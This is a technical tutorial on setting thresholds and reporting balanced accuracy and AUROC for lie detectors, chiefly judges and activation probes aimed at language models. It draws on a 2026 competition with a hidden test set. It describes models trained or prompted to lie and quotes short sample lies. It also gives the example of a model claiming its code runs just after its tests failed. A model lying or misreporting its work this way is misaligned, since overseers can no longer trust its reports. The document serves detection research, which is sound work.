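# Choosing thresholds and reporting balanced accuracy and AUROC for detectors when the test data are undisclosed

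## Scores, decisions and what an undisclosed test withholds

In machine learning, a detector is a program that sorts items into positives and negatives, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or a language model's replies into lies and honest answers. Most detectors give each item a score and label it positive if the score is at or above a fixed threshold. Researchers commonly report two measures of the result. Balanced accuracy evaluates these decisions, so it depends on the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only how well the scores rank positives above negatives, and does not depend on the choice of threshold.

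Someone who holds the labelled test data can find the best threshold by trying every value. In an undisclosed test, the items, their sources and the share of positives are hidden from the builder until scoring is over. The builder has only development data, which is everything they may use to train the detector and set its threshold. Careful builders reserve part of it, the calibration set, only for setting the threshold. Competitions hide their tests so that entrants cannot tune to them. Anyone who deploys a detector is in much the same position as those entrants, because the transcripts it will score are not yet available.

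### From a transcript to a decision

In a 2026 lie-detection competition, the item to be scored is the whole transcript, meaning the query and the reply together, and the label records whether the reply is a lie. In one example from the development data, a language model trained to lie rejects a statement about Fiji on the ground that Fiji is a brand of bottled water, not a country. EleutherAI (2026), a research group that took part, lists this reply among its sample lies. The lie-detection case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also scores whole transcripts. It defines a lie narrowly, as a reply in which the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right.

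Two kinds of detector recur in this field. A judge is a language model prompted to assess another model's transcript, and the probability it puts on the answer "deceptive" can serve as the score. A probe is a small classifier that reads the examined model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to each word. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, average the activations over the words of the reply into a single vector z, and then measure how far z points along a fixed direction d:

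score = ⟨z, d/‖d‖⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, and dividing by ‖d‖ keeps the length of d from affecting the score. The sign of d is chosen so that a higher score means a lie is more likely.

A probe's score has no natural unit. A score of 3.1 for the Fiji reply can't be interpreted without knowing what honest replies score. The threshold is therefore part of the detector, and a probe supplied without one is incomplete. The repository for Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, an entry in the same competition, stores the complete detector in one frozen file, which contains the direction, a constant, the operating threshold and the figures for standardising the activations.

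### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a judge scores ten replies. Four are lies, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Six are honest, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The builder has set the threshold at 0.6.

| | Flagged (0.6 or higher) | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 3 true positives | 1 false negative |
| Honest | 1 false positive | 5 true negatives |

Prevalence, the share of items that are positive, is 4 in 10. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of lies that the detector flags, is 3/4. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of honest replies that it flags, is 1/6. Each rate looks at one row of the table and ignores the other. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the FPR:

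balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 = (0.750 + 0.833) / 2 = 0.792

Plain accuracy is close to balanced accuracy here, at 8 right out of 10. The two differ more for a detector that flags nothing. It gets 6 of these 10 replies right, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, because it catches no lies and clears every honest reply. A detector that flags everything also gets 0.5, and flipping a coin gives 0.5 on average, whatever proportion of the replies are lies.

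As the threshold falls from above 0.9, the detector flags more replies, including honest ones. Plotting the TPR against the FPR at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With points written as (FPR, TPR), the curve runs from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. This detector's curve passes through (0, 0.5) at a threshold of 0.8, (0.167, 0.75) at 0.6 and (0.5, 1) at 0.4.

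AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Four lies and six honest replies make 24 pairs. The lie scores higher in 20 of them and ties in one (0.4 against 0.4), so AUROC is 20.5/24, or 0.854. As before, 0.5 is chance level. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank honest replies above lies, which happens with real probes more often than one might expect.

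The count of pairs depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size or the threshold. Adding 0.2 to all ten scores therefore leaves AUROC at 0.854, even though one score now exceeds 1. But if the threshold stays at 0.6, the detector now flags all four lies and three honest replies, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.750. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would restore it to 0.792. The difference of 0.042 is the threshold loss, defined as the best balanced accuracy that any threshold could reach on the test data minus the balanced accuracy of the submitted threshold.

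### Two normal curves

Ten replies are enough to illustrate the definitions but not much else. A better running example uses two normal (bell-shaped) distributions of scores, each with a standard deviation of 1. Honest items have a mean score of 0, and lies have a mean of 2.

AUROC follows quickly. Draw one lie and one honest item at random and subtract the honest score from the lie's. The difference itself follows a normal curve, with mean 2 and standard deviation √(1 + 1) = 1.414. The lie scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, so

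AUROC = Φ(2 / 1.414) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

At threshold t, the TPR is Φ(2 − t) and the FPR is Φ(−t). At t = 0 the detector catches 97.7% of lies and flags half of the honest items. At t = 2 it catches half of the lies and flags 2.3% of the honest items. At t = 1 it catches 84.1% of lies and flags 15.9% of the honest items, for a balanced accuracy of 0.841. The detector's AUROC is the same at all three thresholds.

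Real scores may not look like this. A judge's probabilities can bunch up near 0 and 1, and honest items can fall into several clumps with different scores. We use the two curves because they allow exact arithmetic.

### Aletheia's Quest

The competition that supplied the Fiji reply is a useful practical example because it required both scores and decisions and kept the final test hidden. Cadenza Labs, a group that studies lie detection, ran it in July 2026 with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service led from Northeastern University that lets researchers run large open models remotely. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, paid for it. The competition's page, *Aletheia's Quest* (Cadenza Labs, 2026), lists its dates as 29 June to 26 July, though EleutherAI counted 31 days.

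Nine teams, separate from both the entrants and the organisers, built the data. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the organisers' March call for proposals, offered each accepted team a $10,000 stipend, and more on delivery, to produce lies that are hard for existing detectors to catch. Each row held the model's name, a conversation ending with a message from that model, and a true-or-false label for that message. In the call, the organisers told the teams to keep their datasets private until after the competition and said that entrants would be building general-purpose detectors, not ones tailored to a single dataset.

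The rules define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. The organisers took a model's beliefs to be what it consistently shows it knows, including when it is not under pressure to lie. The call gives the example of a model that reports that it has fixed the code and that the code runs, just after seeing its tests fail. The definition came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of 72,863 labelled replies.

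EleutherAI objects that the definition leaves out the intention to deceive. For example, a model may announce that it is about to give a deceptive answer as an exercise, and then place Ankara in Luxembourg. Under the rules this is a lie, though nobody is misled. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, raise a different concern, that the model should know it is lying in the context where it lies, and that a belief shown somewhere else does not establish this. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The definition matters because it decides which items are positives. A judge that understands lying in the everyday sense will give the Ankara reply a low score, and the test will count that as a miss.

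In the black-box track, a detector could read the transcript, question the suspect model further and consult a smaller trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. The white-box track added access to the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. The suspect models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families, had 27 to 120 billion parameters, and included versions fine-tuned to lie in particular styles. Detectors had no internet access and were limited to 30 minutes for each 400-row dataset. Thirty teams signed up, and 19 made at least one submission.

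While the competition ran, a leaderboard scored the detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. According to the call for proposals, Liars' Bench was to be used for validation. EleutherAI did not know what Iris and Notus contained and saw only its results on them. Each submission returned an index, a score and a binary decision for every transcript, so every team had to choose a threshold. According to the page, the ranking would use average AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, but for the first three weeks the leaderboard ranked by balanced accuracy.

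The final test stayed hidden throughout. Al Zami and colleagues, who ran their own detectors on it afterwards, describe ten datasets of between 154 and 400 rows. The ranking used the mean of the per-dataset AUROCs, with each dataset weighted equally. The alternative, a pooled metric, computes AUROC once over the items from all the datasets.

### What the builder cannot see

Organisers who hide a test can withhold at least five things: the prevalence of lies, the scores of honest items, the scores of lies, the topics, and the model being tested. Prevalence is the only one that changes just the mix of classes. A new topic or model matters because it shifts the scores of honest items, lies, or both.

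The two curves show how much each change reduces the detector's performance when the builder has fixed the threshold at 1 and the test data then differ from the development data in one respect.

| On the test | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.921 |
| Prevalence falls from 50% to 10% | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.921 |
| Honest items score 1 higher | 0.841 | 0.500 | 0.671 | 0.760 |
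| Lies score 1 lower | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.760 |
| Both score 1 higher | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.921 |

When only one of the curves moves towards the other, the detector has become worse at telling lies from honesty, and very little of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold. The best threshold for the new curves would give 0.691, compared with the 0.671 obtained. When both curves shift equally in the same direction, the detector separates lies from honesty as well as before, so AUROC doesn't change, and the whole drop of about 0.10 in balanced accuracy is threshold loss.

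The prevalence of lies in Aletheia's Quest varied widely. Every balanced accuracy that EleutherAI published for Iris and Notus is a multiple of 1/400, up to rounding, as it would be if each set had 200 lies and 200 honest replies. The final test was much less even. In Al Zami and colleagues' table, lies make up 26 of 172 rows (15%) in one dataset and 152 of 200 (76%) in another. A fixed threshold does not depend on prevalence, but a team that assumed an even split and flagged the top half of the scores in each dataset would have flagged 86 of the 172 rows in the first. At least 60 of those would have been honest replies, an FPR of at least 41% even with perfect scores.

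Changing the prevalence of lies leaves the scores unchanged only if the test keeps the same kinds of honest items and the same kinds of lies. Test builders who want a smaller share of lies usually have to add honest items, and these may score differently from the existing ones.

Al Zami and colleagues report a detector whose false positive rate depends heavily on the kind of honest answer it is given. The detector is a direction built from role-plays of characters who deny knowing things, and they set its threshold to flag 1% of a model's answers to ordinary instructions. They then ran it on a part of Liars' Bench where Llama-3.3-70B, asked about hazardous subjects, either claims to know the answer or denies it, and where some of the denials are true. The detector flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials. Its balanced accuracy was still 0.910, because only 135 of the 2,000 honest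 answers were denials and it flagged practically none of the others. If all the honest answers had been denials, the same detector at the same threshold would have had a balanced accuracy of (0.88 + 0.05)/2, or about 0.47, which is worse than guessing. Anyone building a detector like this needs to know what kinds of honest answer the test contains, which they can't check if the test is undisclosed.

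Detector performance also depends on the kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues compared models prompted to lie with models that had learned to lie in training. For three detectors that read activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on the prompted lies and between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained ones. Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show whether the scores stopped separating the classes or only shifted relative to the threshold. EleutherAI's results suggest that the scores stopped separating the classes, at least for some probes. It ran five linear probes on a wide collection of deception datasets, and each probe ranked honest replies above lies on at least one dataset.

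A change of topic can move a detector's scores, and an experiment by EleutherAI isolates one way this happens. It used 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time. All 120 were paired with the same reply, a polite statement that the model did not know. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest, so its wording gave no clue to the label. Three judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The most likely explanation is that a judge able to answer the question itself is more inclined to rate the reply a lie. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question was itself a predictor of the label, with an AUROC of about 0.82. A judge's scores therefore depend on how well it knows the subject, and they will change if the test moves from capital cities to a specialist field.

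The sample lies that EleutherAI quotes from the development data for Aletheia's Quest are nearly all short false statements of fact, but fact-checking is little help with some of the hidden topics. One dataset came from Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which players conceal their roles. Al Zami and colleagues report that the best white-box entry on it reached an AUROC of 0.610, while the best entry on another of the ten datasets reached 0.992.

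Changing the model can matter as much as changing the lie, particularly for probes, because each model has its own activations. One of the organisers' baseline probes, run on Iris, had an AUROC of 0.950 on Qwen, 0.812 on Gemma and 0.475 on Nemotron. Al Zami and colleagues found the same problem with a direction that they rebuilt for each model using the same method. On the hazardous-subject questions, its AUROC was 0.912 for Llama but 0.187 for Qwen2.5-72B, so on Qwen it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. They suspected that Qwen had played its roles badly when they built the direction. After they got it to play them much better, the direction still did worse on Qwen than an ordinary probe, and they leave the cause open. Entrants in Aletheia's Quest knew the three model families in advance, but an undisclosed test may not reveal which families it uses.

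## Setting a threshold to maximise balanced accuracy

In EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* (2026), a baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.950 on Qwen's Iris transcripts but a balanced accuracy of only 0.635. The probe ranked the replies well, but its threshold was badly set. A builder with labelled development data can avoid this, at least on test data that resemble the development data, by trying every threshold and keeping the one with the highest balanced accuracy.

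### Trying every threshold

The builder sorts the calibration items by score, treats each distinct score as a possible threshold, and computes the TPR and FPR there. The best threshold is the one with the largest difference between them:

J = TPR − FPR

Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, wanted an objective way to rate medical tests that make some mistakes, and to decide whether two such tests really differ. J is 0 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Balanced accuracy carries the same information on a different scale:

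balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 = (1 + J) / 2

The threshold with the highest J therefore also has the highest balanced accuracy. For the ten replies in the previous section, the search looks like this:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | J | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
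| 0.6 | 0.750 | 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.792 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.708 |
| 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

J falls at 0.7 and then rises again at 0.6, so the search has to cover the whole list. Stopping at the first peak would have given 0.8.

The best row is 0.6, but any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.6 flags the same four replies, so the data give no reason to prefer one end of that range. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023), in *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints*, take the midpoint between the neighbouring scores, which here is 0.55. That threshold would flag a new lie that scored 0.59, but a threshold of 0.6 would miss it.

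On the ROC curve, J is the vertical distance between a point and the diagonal that represents guessing. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out a more practical meaning. Suppose someone uses a detector to estimate how often a model lies. If the true share of lies is x, the share of replies that the detector flags is

TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

When the share of lies, x, rises by 10 percentage points, the flagged share rises by 10J points. With a J of 0.583, a model that lies 10 points more often than another appears to lie only 5.8 points more often. Someone comparing models by their flagged shares therefore wants the highest possible J, whatever the share of lies.

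Collot and colleagues also advise choosing the threshold on labelled data that are not used to rate the judge. The highest of many J values is partly due to luck, so the 0.792 in the table probably overstates how well a threshold of 0.55 would do on new replies.

### Where the two score curves cross

With a large enough sample, the distributions of scores approach two smooth density curves, f₁ for lies and f₀ for honest items. Lowering the threshold slightly from t flags more lies, in proportion to f₁(t), and more honest items, in proportion to f₀(t). This raises J if f₁(t) is larger than f₀(t) and lowers it if f₁(t) is smaller. The optimum is therefore at a score where the two curves cross.

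*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* contains a short proof of a more general result. For any set S of items that a detector might flag, *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) writes balanced accuracy as

½ + ½ ∫ₛ (p₁ − p₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of positives and negatives. The integral is largest when S contains every item for which p₁ is at least p₀ and nothing else. Prevalence does not appear in the formula, so it has no effect on the best set.

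In the running example, the two curves are mirror images around 1.0 and cross there. At that threshold, J is 0.683 and balanced accuracy reaches its maximum of 0.841. *Optimal cut-point definition in biomarkers* gives the general result that the optimum is μ/2 when the means are 0 and μ and the spreads are equal. Two other criteria that medical researchers use, the largest product of TPR and true negative rate and the ROC point nearest the top-left corner, give the same threshold.

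The best threshold is not halfway between the means if the spreads differ. Suppose the lies had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, as might happen if some were blatant and others subtle. The curves would then cross twice, at 1.24 and at −2.57, because lies would outnumber honest items at both extremes. The best threshold is 1.24, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.770. The other crossing is the worst possible threshold, since nearly every honest item scores above it and would be flagged. Flagging the very low scores as well would raise balanced accuracy to 0.773, but that requires a second threshold, and few builders would trust such a rule on unfamiliar data for so small a gain.

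### The cut-off for a probability

Some detectors output a probability that an item is a lie. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 30% of the items that get 0.3 are lies. Flagging everything from 0.5 upwards maximises balanced accuracy only when half the calibration data are lies.

The right cut-off follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the prevalence of lies in the data used for calibration. The probability that an item with score s is a lie is

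p(s) = π f₁(s) / (π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s))

At the optimal threshold, f₁ and f₀ are equal, so they cancel and p(s) = π. Above that threshold, lies are denser, so p(s) is greater than π. To maximise balanced accuracy, the builder should therefore flag an item when its probability of being a lie is at least π, the prevalence of lies in the calibration data.

In the running example, a reply with a score of 1.0 gets a probability of 0.5 if half the calibration data are lies, and 0.1 if a tenth are. The cut-off also moves from 0.5 to 0.1, so the decision stays the same. The cut-off depends on the prevalence of lies built into the probabilities, whatever the prevalence in the test. A builder who calibrated on 10% lies should therefore keep the cut-off at 0.1 even on a test with 40% lies, provided that the scores within each class have not changed. If the fitting procedure gave lies and honest replies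 equal total weight, the built-in prevalence is 0.5 regardless of the raw counts.

A judge's stated probabilities need more caution, because the share of lies among replies it rates at 0.3 may not be 30%. The builder can calibrate the probabilities first, or treat them as ordinary scores and search every threshold.

The prevalence cut-off is easy to confuse with a rule that flags a share of items equal to the prevalence. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* calls this second rule prevalence-matched and recommends it for estimating how common a condition is, because it produces about as many false positives as false negatives. It is the wrong rule for maximising balanced accuracy. With 10% lies in the running example, flagging the top 10% of scores would put the threshold at about 1.72 and give a balanced accuracy of 0.784,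 compared with 0.841 at the optimum.

Maximising J also commits the builder to a view of how bad each mistake is. In decision theory, the best policy is to flag an item when its probability exceeds

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

A cut-off of 0.1 is best under this policy only if missing a lie is nine times as bad as flagging an honest reply. At a prevalence of 50%, the two mistakes would have to be equally bad. Smits (2010) doubts that such ratios reflect what decision-makers want, and objects that they change with prevalence (*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*). *From blue November to broader diagnosis* reports that Youden noted that missing an illness is especially harmful when delay worsens it, and that false alarms use up resources that sick patients need.

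For anyone deploying a detector, Smits's objection is a good one. A version of J with explicit costs, in *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker*, maximises TPR + R × (1 − FPR), where

R = (cost of a false positive / benefit of a true positive) × (1 − π) / π

Plain J is the case R = 1. An entrant in a competition that reports balanced accuracy cannot choose the weights, because the organisers have already fixed them.

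### Default and hand-set cut-offs

The habit of using 0.5 comes from the classic result that flagging items with a probability above 0.5 maximises plain accuracy. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) cites this result and warns that plain accuracy can be a poor measure on imbalanced data. If only a tenth of the calibration data in the running example were lies, a cut-off of 0.5 would correspond to a score of 2.10, and the detector would miss more than half the lies.

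Researchers who use judges often set the threshold by hand. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, asked GPT-5.5 Pro to grade from 0 to 10 how confident it was that a model had lied. In their prompt, 5 meant unsure, 6 or 7 meant "quite likely lying", and 8 to 10 meant "definitely lying". They counted a reply as a lie if its grade was 8 or above, and chose this threshold by judgement instead of tuning it on validation data.

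A threshold of 8 looks too high under the prevalence rule. The test of prompted lying paired an honest prompt with a lying prompt for each question, so about half the replies were meant to be lies. If the judge's grades matched the definitions in its prompt, most replies graded 6 or 7 would be lies, and flagging them would raise balanced accuracy. A threshold of 8 misses those lies but produces fewer false positives.

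The choice of threshold probably reduced balanced accuracy only slightly on most models. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.92 or more on 23 of the 32 models that Cooney and colleagues list, which leaves little room for improvement from a better threshold. It did far worse on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, where it scored between 0.52 and 0.60. These models do not write out their reasoning before they answer, so the judge had much less to read. Balanced accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether a lower threshold would have helped on these four models.

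A threshold set by hand needs no labelled data and can't overfit them, which is an advantage when the development data are few or unlike the test data. But it is specific to one judge and one prompt. If a builder replaces GPT-5.5 Pro with a smaller model, or rewords the description of the grades, a grade of 8 may mean something different. Even a few dozen labelled transcripts would show whether most lies now get a grade of 6.

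### Coarse and tied scores

A scale from 0 to 10 has eleven values, so at most ten thresholds flag some replies and not others. There are fewer if the judge never uses some of the grades. No threshold can separate replies that share a score. In the table above, one lie and one honest reply both score 0.4, so any threshold low enough to catch that lie also flags the honest reply.

Suppose the detector in the running example reported its scores only as whole numbers. Every item between 0.5 and 1.5 would score 1, and the builder could flag all of them or none. Balanced accuracy would be 0.812 either way, compared with 0.841 for the unrounded scores. Flagging half of the tied items at random would not help, because the expected balanced accuracy lies between that of flagging all and flagging none.

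The better remedy is a finer score. One part of EleutherAI's white-box detector asked the suspect model whether its own reply had been accurate and honest, then measured how much more likely the model was to answer "no" than "yes". This gives a continuous score from a yes-or-no question. Averaging a judge's grades over several runs also breaks up ties. A builder who plans to average grades and wants to separate sevens from eights should set the threshold at 7.5, not 8, and then recheck it, since averaged grades bunch less at the ends of the scale.

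### Several development datasets

Builders often have several development datasets, each with its own best threshold. They can choose a single threshold that maximises balanced accuracy on the pooled items, the average balanced accuracy over the datasets, or the lowest balanced accuracy on any single dataset. These aims can lead to different thresholds even when the detector separates lies from honest replies equally well on every dataset.

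In each of three example datasets, half of the items are lies. Dataset A has 200 items, and its scores follow the two curves of the running example. Dataset B also has 200 items, but all its scores are 0.5 higher than in A. Dataset C has 600 items, with all scores 2 higher than in A. The best thresholds are 1.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 3.0 for C. The table gives the balanced accuracy on each dataset at five shared thresholds, with the best result for each aim in bold.

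| Threshold | A | B | C | Pooled | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.579 | 0.678 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| 1.5 | 0.812 | 0.841 | 0.651 | 0.721 | **0.768** | 0.651 |
| 2.0 | 0.739 | 0.812 | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.763 | **0.739** |
| 2.5 | 0.651 | 0.739 | 0.812 | **0.765** | 0.734 | 0.651 |
| 3.0 | 0.579 | 0.651 | 0.841 | 0.751 | 0.690 | 0.579 |

The best threshold for the pooled result is 2.5, because C supplies 60% of the items. The best for the average is 1.5, which is close to the optima of both A and B. The best for the worst case is 2.0, halfway between the two extremes. A finer search would move the threshold for the average to roughly 1.7 and leave the other two about the same.

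Pooling the development datasets is hard to justify when the test data are undisclosed. It gives larger datasets more weight, but a dataset's size usually reflects how easy it was to make, not how closely the test data will resemble it. Uneven prevalence adds to the problem because the pooled TPR then depends mostly on the datasets with many lies, and the pooled FPR on those with many honest replies. The builder might in effect choose a threshold that separates one dataset's lies from another's honest replies.

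If the test will count each dataset equally, as Cadenza Labs' AUROC ranking did, the natural aim is to maximise average balanced accuracy across the development datasets. The worst result also matters, because nobody knows which development dataset the test will resemble most. In the table, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 lowers the average by only 0.005 and raises the worst result by 0.087, so 2.0 looks like the better choice.

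If the threshold is chosen only to maximise balanced accuracy on the worst dataset, one small or badly labelled dataset can decide it for all the others. If the detector ranks honest replies above lies on one of the datasets, as each of EleutherAI's five probes did on at least one, any useful threshold may score below 0.5 there. The search will then select a threshold that flags everything or nothing, because that guarantees 0.5 on every dataset. No threshold can fix a reversed ranking, so the builder has to change the detector or restrict the kinds of transcript it is used on.

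### How much the chosen threshold depends on the sample

The threshold with the highest J in a small sample can be far from the true optimum. Thiele and Hirschfeld cite a review in which 27 studies of a depression questionnaire found 17 different "optimal" cut-offs, ranging from 7 to 27. One of the studies had only six positive cases.

In the running example, suppose a builder draws 50 lies and 50 honest items from the two curves and picks the threshold with the highest J. By the standard large-sample approximation, the chosen threshold will vary around 1.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.28. If the builder knew that the curves were normal with equal spreads, they could use the midpoint between the two sample means, whose standard deviation is only 0.10. The error of the highest-J threshold shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many items,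 while halving the error of the midpoint takes four times as many.

Much of this variation is harmless, because balanced accuracy changes little near its maximum. In the running example, a threshold that is off by 0.2 lowers balanced accuracy by 0.005, and one that is off by 0.5 lowers it by 0.029. With 50 items in each class, the average loss from searching is about 0.01. The loss can be larger if the scores shift on the test. If both curves moved down by 1, a threshold of 1.0 would give 0.739 and a threshold of 1.5 would give 0.651, so the same error of 0.5 would lower balanced accuracy by 0.087.

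Bootstrapping shows how unstable a chosen threshold is. The builder resamples the calibration items with replacement, drawing lies and honest items separately to keep the number of each fixed, and finds the threshold with the highest J on the new sample. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting thresholds gives a range for the choice. If the calibration set contains several versions of the same question, resampling whole questions is safer because the versions are not independent.

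The best threshold can vary widely while the AUROC changes little, as two medical studies from 2026 show. In *PIVKA-II and hematological parameters in hepatocellular carcinoma and non-malignant chronic liver disease*, a study of a blood marker for liver cancer, correcting for overfitting changed the AUROC by less than 0.001, to 0.753, but the bootstrapped thresholds ran from 59 to 716. *Beyond Modified Transudates*, on a test for a viral disease in cats, reported a best threshold of 6.30 with a range of 3.62 to 17.42, while the AUROC ranged from 0.924 to 0.990. The researchers had fixed a threshold of 7.54 in advance, and it gave the same TPR and FPR as 6.30. A wide range of thresholds may therefore make little difference to the results, so it is worth recording the balanced accuracy at both ends of the range.

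The bootstrapped thresholds often form several clusters, as Thiele and Hirschfeld note, because the search jumps between a few gaps in the observed scores. Smoothing the scores first reduces these jumps. *Estimation of the Youden Index and its associated cutoff point* (2005) compares the plain search with three alternatives: assuming normal curves, transforming the scores until they look normal, and kernel smoothing. Kernel smoothing replaces each score with a small bell curve and adds up the curves within each class. The builder can then set the threshold where the two totals cross.

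Each alternative makes its own assumption. In Thiele and Hirschfeld's simulations, methods that assumed normal curves did well on normal data, but on skewed data with 500 items, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true optimum less than half the time. Kernel smoothing makes no assumption about the overall shape, but the result depends on the width of the small curves. Curves that are too wide blur the crossing, and ones that are too narrow bring back the jumps. Judges' probabilities that bunch near 0 and 1 are especially hard to smooth. Converting them to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), spreads out the ends of the scale, and the builder can then convert the chosen threshold back to a probability.

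## Setting a threshold from a false positive budget

Searching for the highest J requires labelled lies, and many builders have none. Honest replies are much easier to collect, because a model answering ordinary instructions produces thousands of them. They are enough to limit a detector's FPR, though not to estimate how many lies it will catch. The builder chooses a false positive budget, α, which is the share of honest replies the detector may flag, often 1%, and sets the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds.

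### The quantile rule

The builder sorts the scores of n honest items from highest to lowest and flags any new item that scores above the k-th largest, where

k = α(n + 1), rounded down.

With 200 honest replies and a 1% budget, α(n + 1) is 2.01, so k is 2 and the detector flags any reply that scores above the second-highest honest reply. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that use a model's activations to identify malicious prompts, also calibrates on 200 examples. It sets thresholds for 1% and 5% budgets using prompts from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions.

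The n + 1 comes from counting the new item along with the old ones. If a new honest reply comes from the same source as the first 200, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It beats the second-highest calibration score only if it ranks first or second, which happens with probability 2/201, just under 1%. This holds for any score distribution. A 1% budget requires at least 99 honest items, because with fewer, k is 0 and the detector can't flag anything.

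Statisticians know this method as conformal prediction. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to phishing emails and write it as a p-value for each new item x:

p(x) = (1 + number of honest scores at or above the score of x) / (n + 1)

Flagging x when p(x) is at most α gives the same decisions as the rule above. The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for an honest email, not the probability that the email is honest. A builder can attach different actions to different p-values. In their scheme, an analyst reviews emails with a p-value of 0.10 or less, and the system blocks those at 0.005 or less. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) uses the same quantile on human-written texts to limit how often a detector flags them as machine-written.

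### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes only that the scores of the honest calibration items and the honest test items are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The FPR is measured only on honest items, so it doesn't depend on what kind of lies the test contains or how common they are. But the honest test items must resemble the honest calibration items, and a builder can't check this when the test data are undisclosed.

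In the running example, a 1% budget puts the threshold at 2.33. If the honest items in the test score 1 higher than those in the calibration set, the detector flags 9.2% of them. Real detectors can do much worse. Al Zami and colleagues set one to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and it flagged 95% of honest denials. Bista and colleagues show that the FPR is at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the two sets of honest items, the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. If 5% of the test's honest items are of a kind missing from the calibration set, a 1% budget could give an FPR of nearly 6%. A later section covers how well detectors stay within budget on unfamiliar benign data.

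The way the builder collects honest items can break the assumption too. Bista and colleagues point out that emails confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample of legitimate emails, because a filter cleared them, an analyst reviewed them or a customer vouched for them. Lie detection probably has a similar problem. The replies that are easiest to confirm as honest tend to be short statements of well-known facts, and a detector may score a long, hedged answer quite differently.

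Unlabelled lies among the supposedly honest items cause a milder problem. They raise the threshold, so the FPR stays within budget but the detector catches fewer lies. If 1% of a large calibration set in the running example were lies, the threshold would rise from 2.33 to about 2.46, and the TPR would fall from 0.37 to 0.32.

### How far the realised rate can stray

Even when exchangeability holds, the FPR equals the budget only on average over possible calibration sets. A builder has only one, and its second-highest score may be unusually high or low.

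The spread in the FPR follows from the ranking of the honest scores. For each honest score, some share of all honest items would score above it. If the scores are continuous, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The FPR at the k-th largest of n honest scores is the k-th smallest of their n shares, so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whose mean is k/(n + 1).

With 200 honest items and a 1% budget, the realised FPR follows a Beta(2, 199) distribution. The middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 0.1% to 2.8%, and the realised FPR has a 40% chance of exceeding 1%. In the running example, an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to a TPR of about 0.15, and an FPR of 2.8% to a TPR of about 0.53. Two builders with the same detector and the same budget could report very different detection rates only because they sampled different honest replies.

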